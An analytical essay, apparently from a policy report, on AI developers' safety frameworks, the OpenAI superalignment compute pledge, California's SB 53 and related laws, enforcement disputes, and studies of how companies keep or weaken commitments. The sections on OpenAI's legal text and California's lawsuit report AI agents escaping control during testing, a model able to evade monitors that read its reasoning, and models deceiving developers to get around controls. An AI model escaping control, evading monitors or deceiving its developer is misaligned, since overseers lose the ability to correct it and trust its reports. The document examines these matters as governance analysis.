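OpenAI made its best-known safety pledge before it published its framework. In July 2023 it announced that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. A new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to do the work.

Two features of the wording made the exact-sounding figure hard to check. "So far" fixed the total at its 2023 level, so if OpenAI's computing power then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. The four-year period let the company supply little at first and catch up later, so nobody could be sure in any particular year that it was behind.

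Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it anything close to the promised share of computing power and had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

The four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that it has time. But the team that was supposed to use the computing power no longer exists, and without figures from OpenAI, outsiders cannot calculate how much the company's other alignment researchers have received.

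### Do public goals force a company to act?

Anthropic hopes that its Roadmap will be a "forcing function". Many of the goals need people in different departments who don't report to the same manager, and a public target is supposed to get them to work together. As evidence, the company cites its old policy, which it says had this effect on the people working on the ASL-3 safeguards.

That example doesn't separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the rule behind it. Karnofsky gives most of the credit to the leadership's public support, and he may be right, but the threat of a delayed release was also present.

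The Roadmap is a cleaner test because no release depends on it, but several of its goals were so easy that meeting them shows little. Writing the data retention report and choosing the security projects each took a few weeks. Anthropic described its existing alignment assessments as "already fairly similar" to what the Constitution goal required, so that goal was partly complete when the company set it.

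The jailbreak system is better evidence, but Anthropic already had a technical approach in mind in February and needed strong classifiers regardless of its Roadmap. AI models also improved quickly during those months, which probably made the search easier to automate. The public goal may have brought the work forward, but nobody can tell by how much.

Anthropic doesn't think that every important project needs a public goal. After finishing its data retention report, it declined to set another target because "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions". If internal pressure was enough there, it may have been enough elsewhere. Anthropic also delayed the security project in May, moving resources from that public goal to another with a later date. The Roadmap may therefore have led the company to do something while leaving it free to choose what.

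A company that misses such a goal faces few consequences that outsiders can see. Anthropic has to report the result, and it did so candidly when it retired the Constitution goal. It published that news on the same day as four other updates, including the success of the jailbreak system. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's "public goals" are not commitments, and the policy attaches no penalty to missing one. Embarrassment inside the company could matter more, because all full-time employees receive the unredacted Roadmap and can see failures that the public can't.

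OpenAI's computing pledge suggests that public backing from a company's leadership is not enough to ensure that a commitment is kept. The company announced a figure, named a team and put its chief scientist in charge, yet by Leike's account the team still struggled to get resources. A company that breaks promises to its safety staff can lose them, as OpenAI lost Leike to Anthropic, but OpenAI evidently accepted that loss.

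Computing power did go to safety work in August 2026, through compulsory monitoring that uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. The fifth that OpenAI pledged in 2023 was of a different total, and monitoring isn't alignment research. But researchers could not train or test the strongest models with access to tools unless they also ran the monitoring, whereas in 2023 the rest of the company could carry on whether or not the Superalignment team got its share.

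## Does a law that enforces frameworks change what they say?

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine the largest AI developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI responded by writing separate documents for the law and keeping their older frameworks as voluntary policies. OpenAI's legal document covers more kinds of risk than its voluntary one and sets more deadlines, but it leaves out the rule that would halt development of a Critical model. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it relied mainly on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

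### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), became law in September 2025. It applies mainly to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework.

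The Act requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, such as capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally. This is a weak requirement. The Act sets no capability threshold of its own and does not require a company to promise that it will ever withhold a model. A company could apparently cover all ten topics with statements of intent, leaving it few rules of its own to break.

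Earlier bills went further. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and set up a working group to find a different approach. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a similar prohibition, but the state removed it in amendments that brought the Act close to SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that across the American states, the strictest proposals failed and more modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law.

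The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its binding duties under the AI Act to assess and reduce systemic risk. Unlike the two American laws, the Code contains a general prohibition. A company that signs may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model unless it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The company writes and applies its own criteria for what is acceptable.

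| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same companies | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What it must cover | The company's approach to ten topics | Much the same topics | Risk tiers, safeguards, security and responsibilities, for four kinds of risk including loss of control and harmful manipulation |
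| Must the company follow its own text? | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a commitment under the Code |
| How it may amend | Freely, but it must publish material changes with reasons within 30 days | Much as in California | Freely, but it must log changes and send the new text to the EU's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
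| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

None of these regimes requires a regulator to approve an amendment. In California, a company could delete a clause, release a model the next day and publish its reasons weeks later. A prosecutor might argue that the version on the company's website still bound it, because the Act requires a company both to publish its framework and to comply with it. Anthropic's scaling policy is stricter on this point, since a new version must be public by the day it takes effect.

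SB 53 also creates duties that don't depend on what a company has promised. A large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments and their results. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. If Google released a model above the size threshold to the public today and published its model card three weeks later, calling the release a "preview" would not excuse the delay. Anthropic also could not avoid the duty by arguing that access for selected partners is not "public".

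### What counts as violating a vague clause?

The penalty for failing to comply with a framework depends on "the severity of the violation", and only California's attorney general can sue for it. The Act contains no method for determining whether a company has complied.

Whether a company has met a procedural duty with a date is fairly easy to tell. But a company that "aims" to do something has arguably complied if it made any real attempt, and a decision right is even harder to violate.

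The most difficult case is a prohibition that depends on the company's judgement. Suppose a framework forbids release unless safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company releases a model whose safeguards turn out to be poor. If the clause only requires the company to believe its safeguards are sufficient, the state must show that staff thought otherwise, perhaps from internal messages. If the safeguards must actually be sufficient, a court can hear experts and decide for itself. This second reading would turn the clause into what Kaplow calls a standard, and supply the outside judge that voluntary frameworks lack.

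The Act requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours the stricter reading. A company would argue that it is unfair to fine it for breaching words too vague for it to know what was required, though that argument is weaker when the company chose the words. The Act protects statements about compliance that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, but this defence applies to the separate offence of making misleading statements, not to breaking the framework itself.

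It is also unclear how to count violations. If a company should have rated each of three models for four kinds of risk and did none of the ratings, it may have committed three violations or twelve, so the maximum fine could be $3 million or $12 million. Either sum is small compared with the cost of delaying a leading model.

The state can also enforce the law only if it learns of a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Act does protect whistleblowers, and it requires companies to send the state regular, confidential summaries of the risks from their internal models. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) makes the more basic criticism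 that companies have to describe their precautions but not prove that they work.

### OpenAI's legal text has no halt rule

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and designated it as its framework under SB 53. It also serves as the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. The Preparedness Framework remains in force and covers practices that OpenAI says "go beyond current legal requirements".

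| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | A High model must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk | If risk exceeds acceptable levels, no deployment without added safeguards that sufficiently minimize it |
| Development of the most dangerous models | Halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | No halt rule |
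| Large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber ability | Safeguards against misalignment | No specific rule |
| Careless rivals | OpenAI may lower its safeguards on three conditions | No competitor clause |
| Final decision on a model | Leadership, though the board may reverse it | Not stated; refers to the Preparedness Framework for detail |
| Amendment | The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews, leadership decides | Legal staff oversee the process; a board committee sees material changes, which OpenAI publishes with reasons within 30 days |

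The release rule is the only major prohibition that OpenAI carried over into the legal version, where it is vaguer. The voluntary rule applies once a model reaches High, a level that OpenAI defines, whereas the legal rule applies once risk exceeds "acceptable levels", which OpenAI does not define.

The two documents describe dangerous abilities in nearly the same words. The legal text's highest tier for cyberattacks, Tier 3, matches the voluntary text's Critical threshold almost exactly. The voluntary text halts development when a model reaches Critical, but the legal text states no consequence for reaching Tier 3. It does include a provision that a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable. To enforce a halt, the state would have to persuade a court that this permission implies a ban on development when the risk is not acceptable.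 The full framework that OpenAI prepared for the EU is not public and could contain a stricter rule.

Leaving out the competitor clause probably does little to make the legal text stricter in practice. OpenAI cannot cite a reckless rival as a reason to relax its safeguards, but it still decides which level of risk is acceptable. Without the clause, it also has no duty to announce that it has lowered its safeguards.

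In other respects, the law has made OpenAI promise more. Its definition of severe harm starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, far below the level in the Preparedness Framework. Loss of control is a separate category. OpenAI has also added harmful manipulation, a year after dropping the related category of persuasion, but it calls its approach "exploratory" and has defined no tiers for it. OpenAI must decide at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must also reassess the framework every year and, under the EU Code, write a plan to correct any failure to follow it.

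OpenAI's choice of document may not determine which text is enforceable. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risk. The Preparedness Framework fits that description, and OpenAI wrote that the two documents "together" describe its practices. The attorney general could argue that both are enforceable. OpenAI would presumably reply that a company can go further than the law requires without making every extra promise a legal duty.

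### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic separated its documents earlier, in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy".

Here too, the compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than the scaling policy. It includes cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, and by July 2026 it also included harmful manipulation. The scaling policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and automated research. The compliance framework also sets out capability tiers and covers model weight security and incident response.

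The voluntary policy sets out the duty to maintain ASL-3, the regular Risk Reports, the outside reviews and the two clauses that can require a delay. It also sets out the Long-Term Benefit Trust's powers to request a review and approve the reviewers. None of these appear in Anthropic's public summaries of the compliance framework. Anthropic can therefore revise its most distinctive safety rules without changing the document it offers as its legal framework.

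In the December announcement, Anthropic argued that SB 53 ensures that companies cannot abandon their transparency practices "quietly" as models improve or competition grows. The word "quietly" is accurate because the law allows such changes but requires companies to publish an explanation. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It explained the decision at length, so it would probably have satisfied SB 53 even if its scaling policy had been the framework it published to comply with the law.

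Mowshowitz suspected that Anthropic made its safety goals nonbinding to avoid breaching the new state laws. This is less likely because Anthropic had already put its legal duties in a document separate from its scaling policy. But it is still possible, because a court might treat the scaling policy as part of the company's framework, and a false statement about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk could break the law whichever document it appeared in.

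### The allegations against OpenAI

The first public test of the new law came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards", but said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the Preparedness Framework requires.

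Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI accused the watchdog of misreading the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI had explained that the extra safeguards were needed only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on long tasks. The company said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

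The framework's separate list of less developed risks gives OpenAI's reading some support, but the main rule on internal use has no such condition. Under that rule, a model's inability to act alone is only one of the arguments OpenAI can use to meet the requirement. To rely on it, OpenAI has to make the argument and have the SAG assess it, whereas on OpenAI's reading the rule would not apply.

This clause is labelled "disputed" because outsiders can't tell whether staff used the model on a "large scale", and because OpenAI clarified the rule in the same document that announced the release, which is a bad time to do it. If OpenAI had amended the framework, SB 53 would have required it to publish a justification, but the Act has no procedure for a company that reinterprets its framework without changing the text.

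In September, the Midas Project made a second accusation against OpenAI, this time about the new legal document. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the watchdog's claim that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Tyler Johnston, the watchdog's founder, said "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", but that the company then has to follow them. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance and pointed to its system cards and safety frameworks.

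OpenAI's framework commits the company to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and does not explicitly commit it to publishing the result. Readers can convert some of the ratings OpenAI did publish into tiers, since Critical in cybersecurity corresponds to Tier 3.

They cannot do this for loss of control. A model reaches Tier 2 in that category if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI had reported that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to, so a reader would want to know whether that was enough for Tier 2. SB 53 may help more than the framework, because it requires the transparency report to summarise the results of any assessment made under the framework. If OpenAI assigned a tier, it should probably have published it. If it didn't assign one, it would have to show that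 assigning one was inappropriate or impracticable.

A third dispute shows what can happen when a rule stays only in the voluntary text. After the Hugging Face incident in July, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to have met the Critical threshold, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. If the model had met it, the Preparedness Framework's halt rule would have applied. But by then OpenAI had a legal framework without a halt rule, so anyone trying to enforce the rule under SB 53 would first have had to prove that the law covered the Preparedness Framework.

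### California's lawsuit and the federal inquiry

California opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August. It served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November.

The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging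 Face hack*, OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

The front page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 as part of its case, because the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices.

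The older laws have practical advantages over SB 53. SB 53 provides for fines when a company breaks its framework, but not for a court order to change the company's practices. California wants such an order against OpenAI, and wants the company to give up profits from the practices the state complains about. The incident also fits SB 53's reporting rules badly. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

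The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry also rests on a general law, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

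Deception law covers promises that SB 53 might not. A company can deceive customers by describing safeguards it doesn't use, whether in a legal framework, a voluntary policy or a blog post. OpenAI could therefore still be liable if it broke the halt rule while telling the public that it follows it, even with the rule kept out of the legal text. But these laws punish companies for misleading people, not for being unsafe, so a prosecutor would have a weaker case against a company that openly withdraws a promise. The two cases have so far produced accusations and demands for documents, but no findings that either company broke the law. In Europe, regulators have had the power to fine for only four months.

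### Firmer promises or vaguer drafting?

Some supporters of regulation expect liability to make promises firmer, because companies will take more care to keep a promise if breaking it is illegal. Others expect liability to make promises weaker, because lawyers reviewing a draft framework will try to remove sentences a prosecutor could use. OpenAI's two documents provide the best evidence, because the same company wrote both and they describe many of the same dangers.

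The effect of such a law seems to depend on the kind of clause. OpenAI accepted new procedural duties with dates, which it can plan for and meet at a predictable cost. It carried over only one of its major prohibitions, in vaguer form, and left the halt rule and the safeguards for internal use in the voluntary text. It also left the decision rights there, although SB 53 requires a framework to describe the company's internal governance.

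Legal caution is the obvious explanation, but not the only one. The new document follows the structure of the EU Code, which doesn't require a halt rule like OpenAI's. A company that wants a short text for regulators may also leave things out because another document covers them. Vague drafting also predates the liability. OpenAI adopted the phrase "sufficiently minimize" in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law.

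The low fine also complicates the argument. A $1 million fine is too small to make a large company keep an expensive promise, so it should not deter the company from making one either. If lawyers are worried, it is probably more about a public finding that the company broke the law, or about a larger case like California's.

xAI's June 2026 revision went in both directions at once. When the company replaced its numerical limits with a general prohibition in the EU Code's wording, its rule became broader but also harder to break.

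A law could avoid this trade by setting some of the rules itself, as SB 1047 would have done. Companies could not weaken those rules by redrafting their frameworks, but legislators would have to specify thresholds that companies have struggled to define. OpenAI has moved some way towards supporting this approach. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. OpenAI had just paused some of its work on Astra under its voluntary framework, and a stronger law would place similar constraints on its competitors.

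## Does the mix of clauses predict compliance?

No study has yet shown that the mix of clauses predicts compliance. Companies with higher-graded frameworks also did better on an earlier set of safety pledges, but that comparison covers only eight companies, and the grades do not measure how binding the text is. Whether companies keep some kinds of clause more often than others is a separate question. Even if a company kept its reporting duties better than its prohibitions, that would not show that companies with firm frameworks are more reliable than companies with vague ones.

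### Which kinds of clause companies kept

Outsiders can say something about the fate of 24 binding rules between 2023 and December 2026. All of them belong to Anthropic or OpenAI.

| Outcome | Prohibitions | Procedural duties |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | **2:** OpenAI's rules on safeguards for Astra during development and at release | **4:** Anthropic's Risk Report interval, the reports' cut-off date and its Roadmap updates; OpenAI's published test results for Astra |
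| Changed before it applied | **4:** OpenAI's limit at "medium"; Anthropic's security against insiders, its self-copying trigger and its promise to pause | **1:** Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 in advance |
| Breached | **0** | **4:** the lapses that Anthropic reported in 2024, one of them arguable |
| Disputed | **3:** OpenAI's halt rule and its rule on internal use; Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, because of the missing classifiers | **4:** Anthropic's duty to write an affirmative case and its two duties to analyse Mythos Preview; OpenAI's risk tiers |
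| Never tested | **2:** Anthropic's two clauses on delay | **0** |

Of the tested clauses, the companies kept two of nine prohibitions (22%) and four of thirteen procedural duties (31%). This difference means very little, because counting OpenAI's halt rule as "kept" would raise the rate for prohibitions to 33%, above that for procedural duties.

Procedural duties and prohibitions fail in different ways. When Anthropic fell short on procedural duties, it was usually because of a lapse, such as a late evaluation or a weak test. No company has clearly broken a prohibition in its own framework, but Anthropic and OpenAI changed four prohibitions before any clear breach. A prohibition can block a product launch, which gives the company a strong reason to reconsider the rule as the launch approaches.

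Statements of intent seem to have the best compliance record. Companies met four of the seven announced goals that have come due, partly missed one and missed two. But all four successes are Anthropic's, and several of those goals were easy. Decision rights can't be compared, because there is no public record of a safety body using its powers under a framework to overrule management.

### What happens when companies revise their frameworks

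Amendments are much more common than breaches, and the data on them is better. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of twelve companies' frameworks and followed each commitment through twelve revisions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, who must act, what triggers the duty or how strong the obligation is.

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it somewhere less prominent, such as a companion document. The share is about 43% when measured against all 536 commitments that went into a revision, because many came through unchanged. The new versions also added 173 commitments.

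Some of the coding is debatable. Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, though leaving those cases out only lowers the 75% to 70%. Language models did much of the coding, and no second person coded the clauses independently.

Eight of the revisions came with the company's own summary, but for 64% of the material changes the summary did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. This was true of 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The gap nearly disappears if mentioning the general area of a change counts as disclosing it. So companies tend to mention that something in an area has changed, but they are less likely to make clear that it got weaker.

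### Grades for the text

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Total scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, so a much stronger framework was possible using only provisions that companies had already written.

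Firm wording raises a company's score, but describing threats in more detail can too, so the scores measure the quality of the text rather than its mix of clauses. The criterion closest to measuring a prohibition is whether the company will halt development if its safeguards fall short. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the top score of 50% on it. But this score can't measure how binding a commitment is, because OpenAI had promised to "halt further development", while xAI had written only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system.

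Two companies revised their frameworks while the researchers were grading them. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI dropped a commitment to have outside red teams test its safeguards. The researchers marked both companies down, but noted that a company can simplify its public text while improving what it does internally.

G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study, disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework. G42 may also have scored well because a company whose models are far from the dangerous thresholds can promise a great deal with little sacrifice, a possibility SaferAI acknowledges. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from outside the five leading developers.

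### Keeping the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines conduct instead of text. Starting in July 2023, sixteen companies signed eight commitments. The researchers split these into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers scored every company separately, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

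The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%.

Companies scored highest on watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-generated content, averaging 92%. The average is this high partly because companies that make no images or audio automatically got full marks. The eight that do averaged 84%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results section. The difference seems to come entirely from Palantir, which scores zero in one place and full marks in another. On either figure, most companies had published nothing to show that they protected their weights. They may have had good security without disclosing it, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting.

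All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which also promotes the models, but none satisfied the item on helping citizens understand the technology.

The sixteen companies had signed essentially the same text, so differences in wording can't explain why one scored 83% and another 13%. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. Members tend to be larger and build more advanced models, and they may also care more about safety. The study can't separate these explanations.

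### Eight companies in both studies

Eight companies appear in both studies. The last column below shows the share of existing commitments that each company weakened, removed or moved when it revised its framework, calculated from Zhu's counts.

| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | White House score (Wang and colleagues) | Commitments weakened, removed or moved (Zhu) |
|---|---|---|---|
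| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | 103 of 142 (73%) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | 30 of 41 (73%) |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| Google DeepMind (Google) | 20% | 77% | 23 of 72 (32%) |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | No revision |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% | No revision |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% | No revision |

The rank correlation between the eight companies' framework and White House scores is 0.86, where 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If the companies were ranked at random, a correlation this far from zero would occur less than about 2% of the time, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

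But eight companies are too few to show much more than that. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be anywhere from modest to nearly perfect. The result also depends on the companies at the extremes. Anthropic and OpenAI lead both lists, and NVIDIA and Cohere come last in both. Among the four companies in between, the correlation is close to zero (−0.06).

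The White House commitments are also a different document from the frameworks. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, and the eight framework versions that Stelling and colleagues graded all date from 2025, so those versions can't have caused the earlier conduct. Both studies also relied on what companies publish, which gives an advantage to companies that publish a lot.

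The last column shows that Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the best scores for text and conduct, also weakened the largest share of their commitments. This may be because detailed frameworks contain more that experience can prove wrong, or because leading developers reach their own thresholds first and so are the first to find out what they must give up to keep their commitments. The two companies look like the most reliable in the table if amendments are ignored, but counting amendments might make them look the least reliable.

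The comparison is uneven because OpenAI revised its framework before Stelling and colleagues graded it, while Anthropic made the larger of its two revisions afterwards, replacing the version they had graded.

### Other indices

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies separately on their safety frameworks and on risk assessment, meaning the tests the companies had actually carried out. The two sets of grades put the companies in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.95.

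This is weaker evidence than it looks. The same panel gave all the grades from the same evidence, and an expert who admires a company's framework may judge its tests more kindly. Only five of the nine companies had published a framework, so the relevant comparison is limited to those five. The panel also graded companies against absolute standards, so a company could do everything its own framework required and still get a D.

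The Institute doubts that promises predict conduct. It contrasts reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI with those companies' commercial behaviour, and calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition in similar terms. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta got the best grades for their frameworks, and they are also the four companies that the 2026 edition lists as having weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

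Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers openness more generally. In its latest edition, the average score of 13 companies fell by 17 points to 41, partly because the researchers had made the criteria stricter. IBM scored highest, with 95, although it is not one of the twelve companies with a safety framework.

### Why the figures can mislead

Vague promises tend to look well kept because they are hard to break. For example, the pledge to protect children does not specify what a company has to do. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. In the frameworks, vagueness more often leads to disputes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that further testing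 would show a model had crossed a threshold.

Counting only breaches also makes a company look more compliant if it changes a rule before breaking it. By that measure, compliance with the prohibitions is perfect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences.

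The tally also favours secretive companies, because all four breaches in it come from Anthropic's own list. The White House study penalises secrecy, because the researchers treated a lack of published evidence as a failure. Independent checks could correct both errors, but the frameworks provide for few of them. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies 0% for internal audit, and gave all twelve 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

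The hardest bias to remove is that cautious companies may both write firmer rules and behave better. The rules would then predict good conduct without causing it, and a careless company that copied them would behave no better. There is also a bias in the other direction, because watchdogs can accuse a company of breaking a rule only if it has written one. A company with a strict framework will therefore attract more accusations than an equally careful company with a vague one.

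### Evidence from the chemical industry

Other industries have tried self-regulation for longer, and researchers have had better data for judging the results. The best-known case is Responsible Care, which the main American chemical trade association adopted in 1988, a few years after the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to shared principles and codes of practice on issues such as pollution and plant safety. At first, no outside body certified their compliance, and the association did not publicly punish members that fell short.

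*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared the programme's members with chemical companies that had not joined, and found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly. In a 2013 study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to allow for differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't, and estimated that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

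These figures don't carry over to AI companies. Chemical companies signed a shared code, whereas each AI company writes its own framework, and pollution from existing plants is a very different problem from a catastrophe that has not happened. But the studies show that companies can sign an industry code of sensible principles and still do no better than those that stayed out.

The researchers also had two advantages that research on safety frameworks lacks. American law already required plants to report their toxic emissions, so the researchers did not have to rely on what the programme's members chose to disclose. Many chemical companies had also stayed out of the programme, which provided a comparison group. No equivalent register covers the risks that AI models create, and nearly all the leading American AI developers have a framework, leaving few companies for comparison.

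### A better test

A better study would begin before anyone knew the outcomes. Researchers would take every framework in force on a chosen date, split it into clauses and classify each one by kind. They would also write down what would trigger each clause and what would count as complying with it. At least two people should do this independently and publish how often they agreed.

The researchers would need to save the exact files, because a version number does not always identify a single text. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a document without changing its version number. Most of the changes were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed the scope of its whole framework this way to exclude models that only matched the most advanced ones.

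The original clauses would then stay in the study whatever the companies did to them. Medical trials usually treat patients who stop taking a drug similarly, by counting them in the group they started in. If a company deleted a prohibition in month five, the researchers would still count it as a prohibition and record its outcome as "deleted in month five". They would also record whether each amendment strengthened or weakened the clause, and how close the company was to triggering it at the time.

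The main comparison should be between clauses within the same company, to separate the effect of wording from the effect of a company's caution. This would not be enough on its own, because companies probably make firm promises where they expect compliance to be easy. Before the study starts, independent forecasters could therefore estimate the burden of keeping each clause, for instance in weeks of delay, so that researchers could compare rules and aims of similar burden. If a company kept its rules noticeably more often than it met its aims, the wording would seem to matter. If it amended rules away about as often as it missed its aims, firm wording would add little.

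Outsiders can't observe compliance with some clauses, so someone would need access to internal records to check it. Checking every such clause would be expensive, but an auditor could check a random sample, which the company should not be able to predict.

If companies keep 80% of their binding rules and 60% of their stated aims, the study would need about 80 clauses of each kind that had been tested to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if clauses from the same company tend to be kept or broken together. So far, nine prohibitions have been tested, counting the four that companies changed first. The frameworks contain hundreds of commitments, but few have conditions that have arisen and outcomes that outsiders can see.

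Part of the work could start now, because Zhu has published the collected frameworks and the coding of every change, which other researchers could sort by kind of clause. Zhu also proposes requiring companies to list each material change to a commitment and state its direction, which would make amendments much easier to count. The EU's AI Office already receives revised frameworks, so it could begin counting without a new law.
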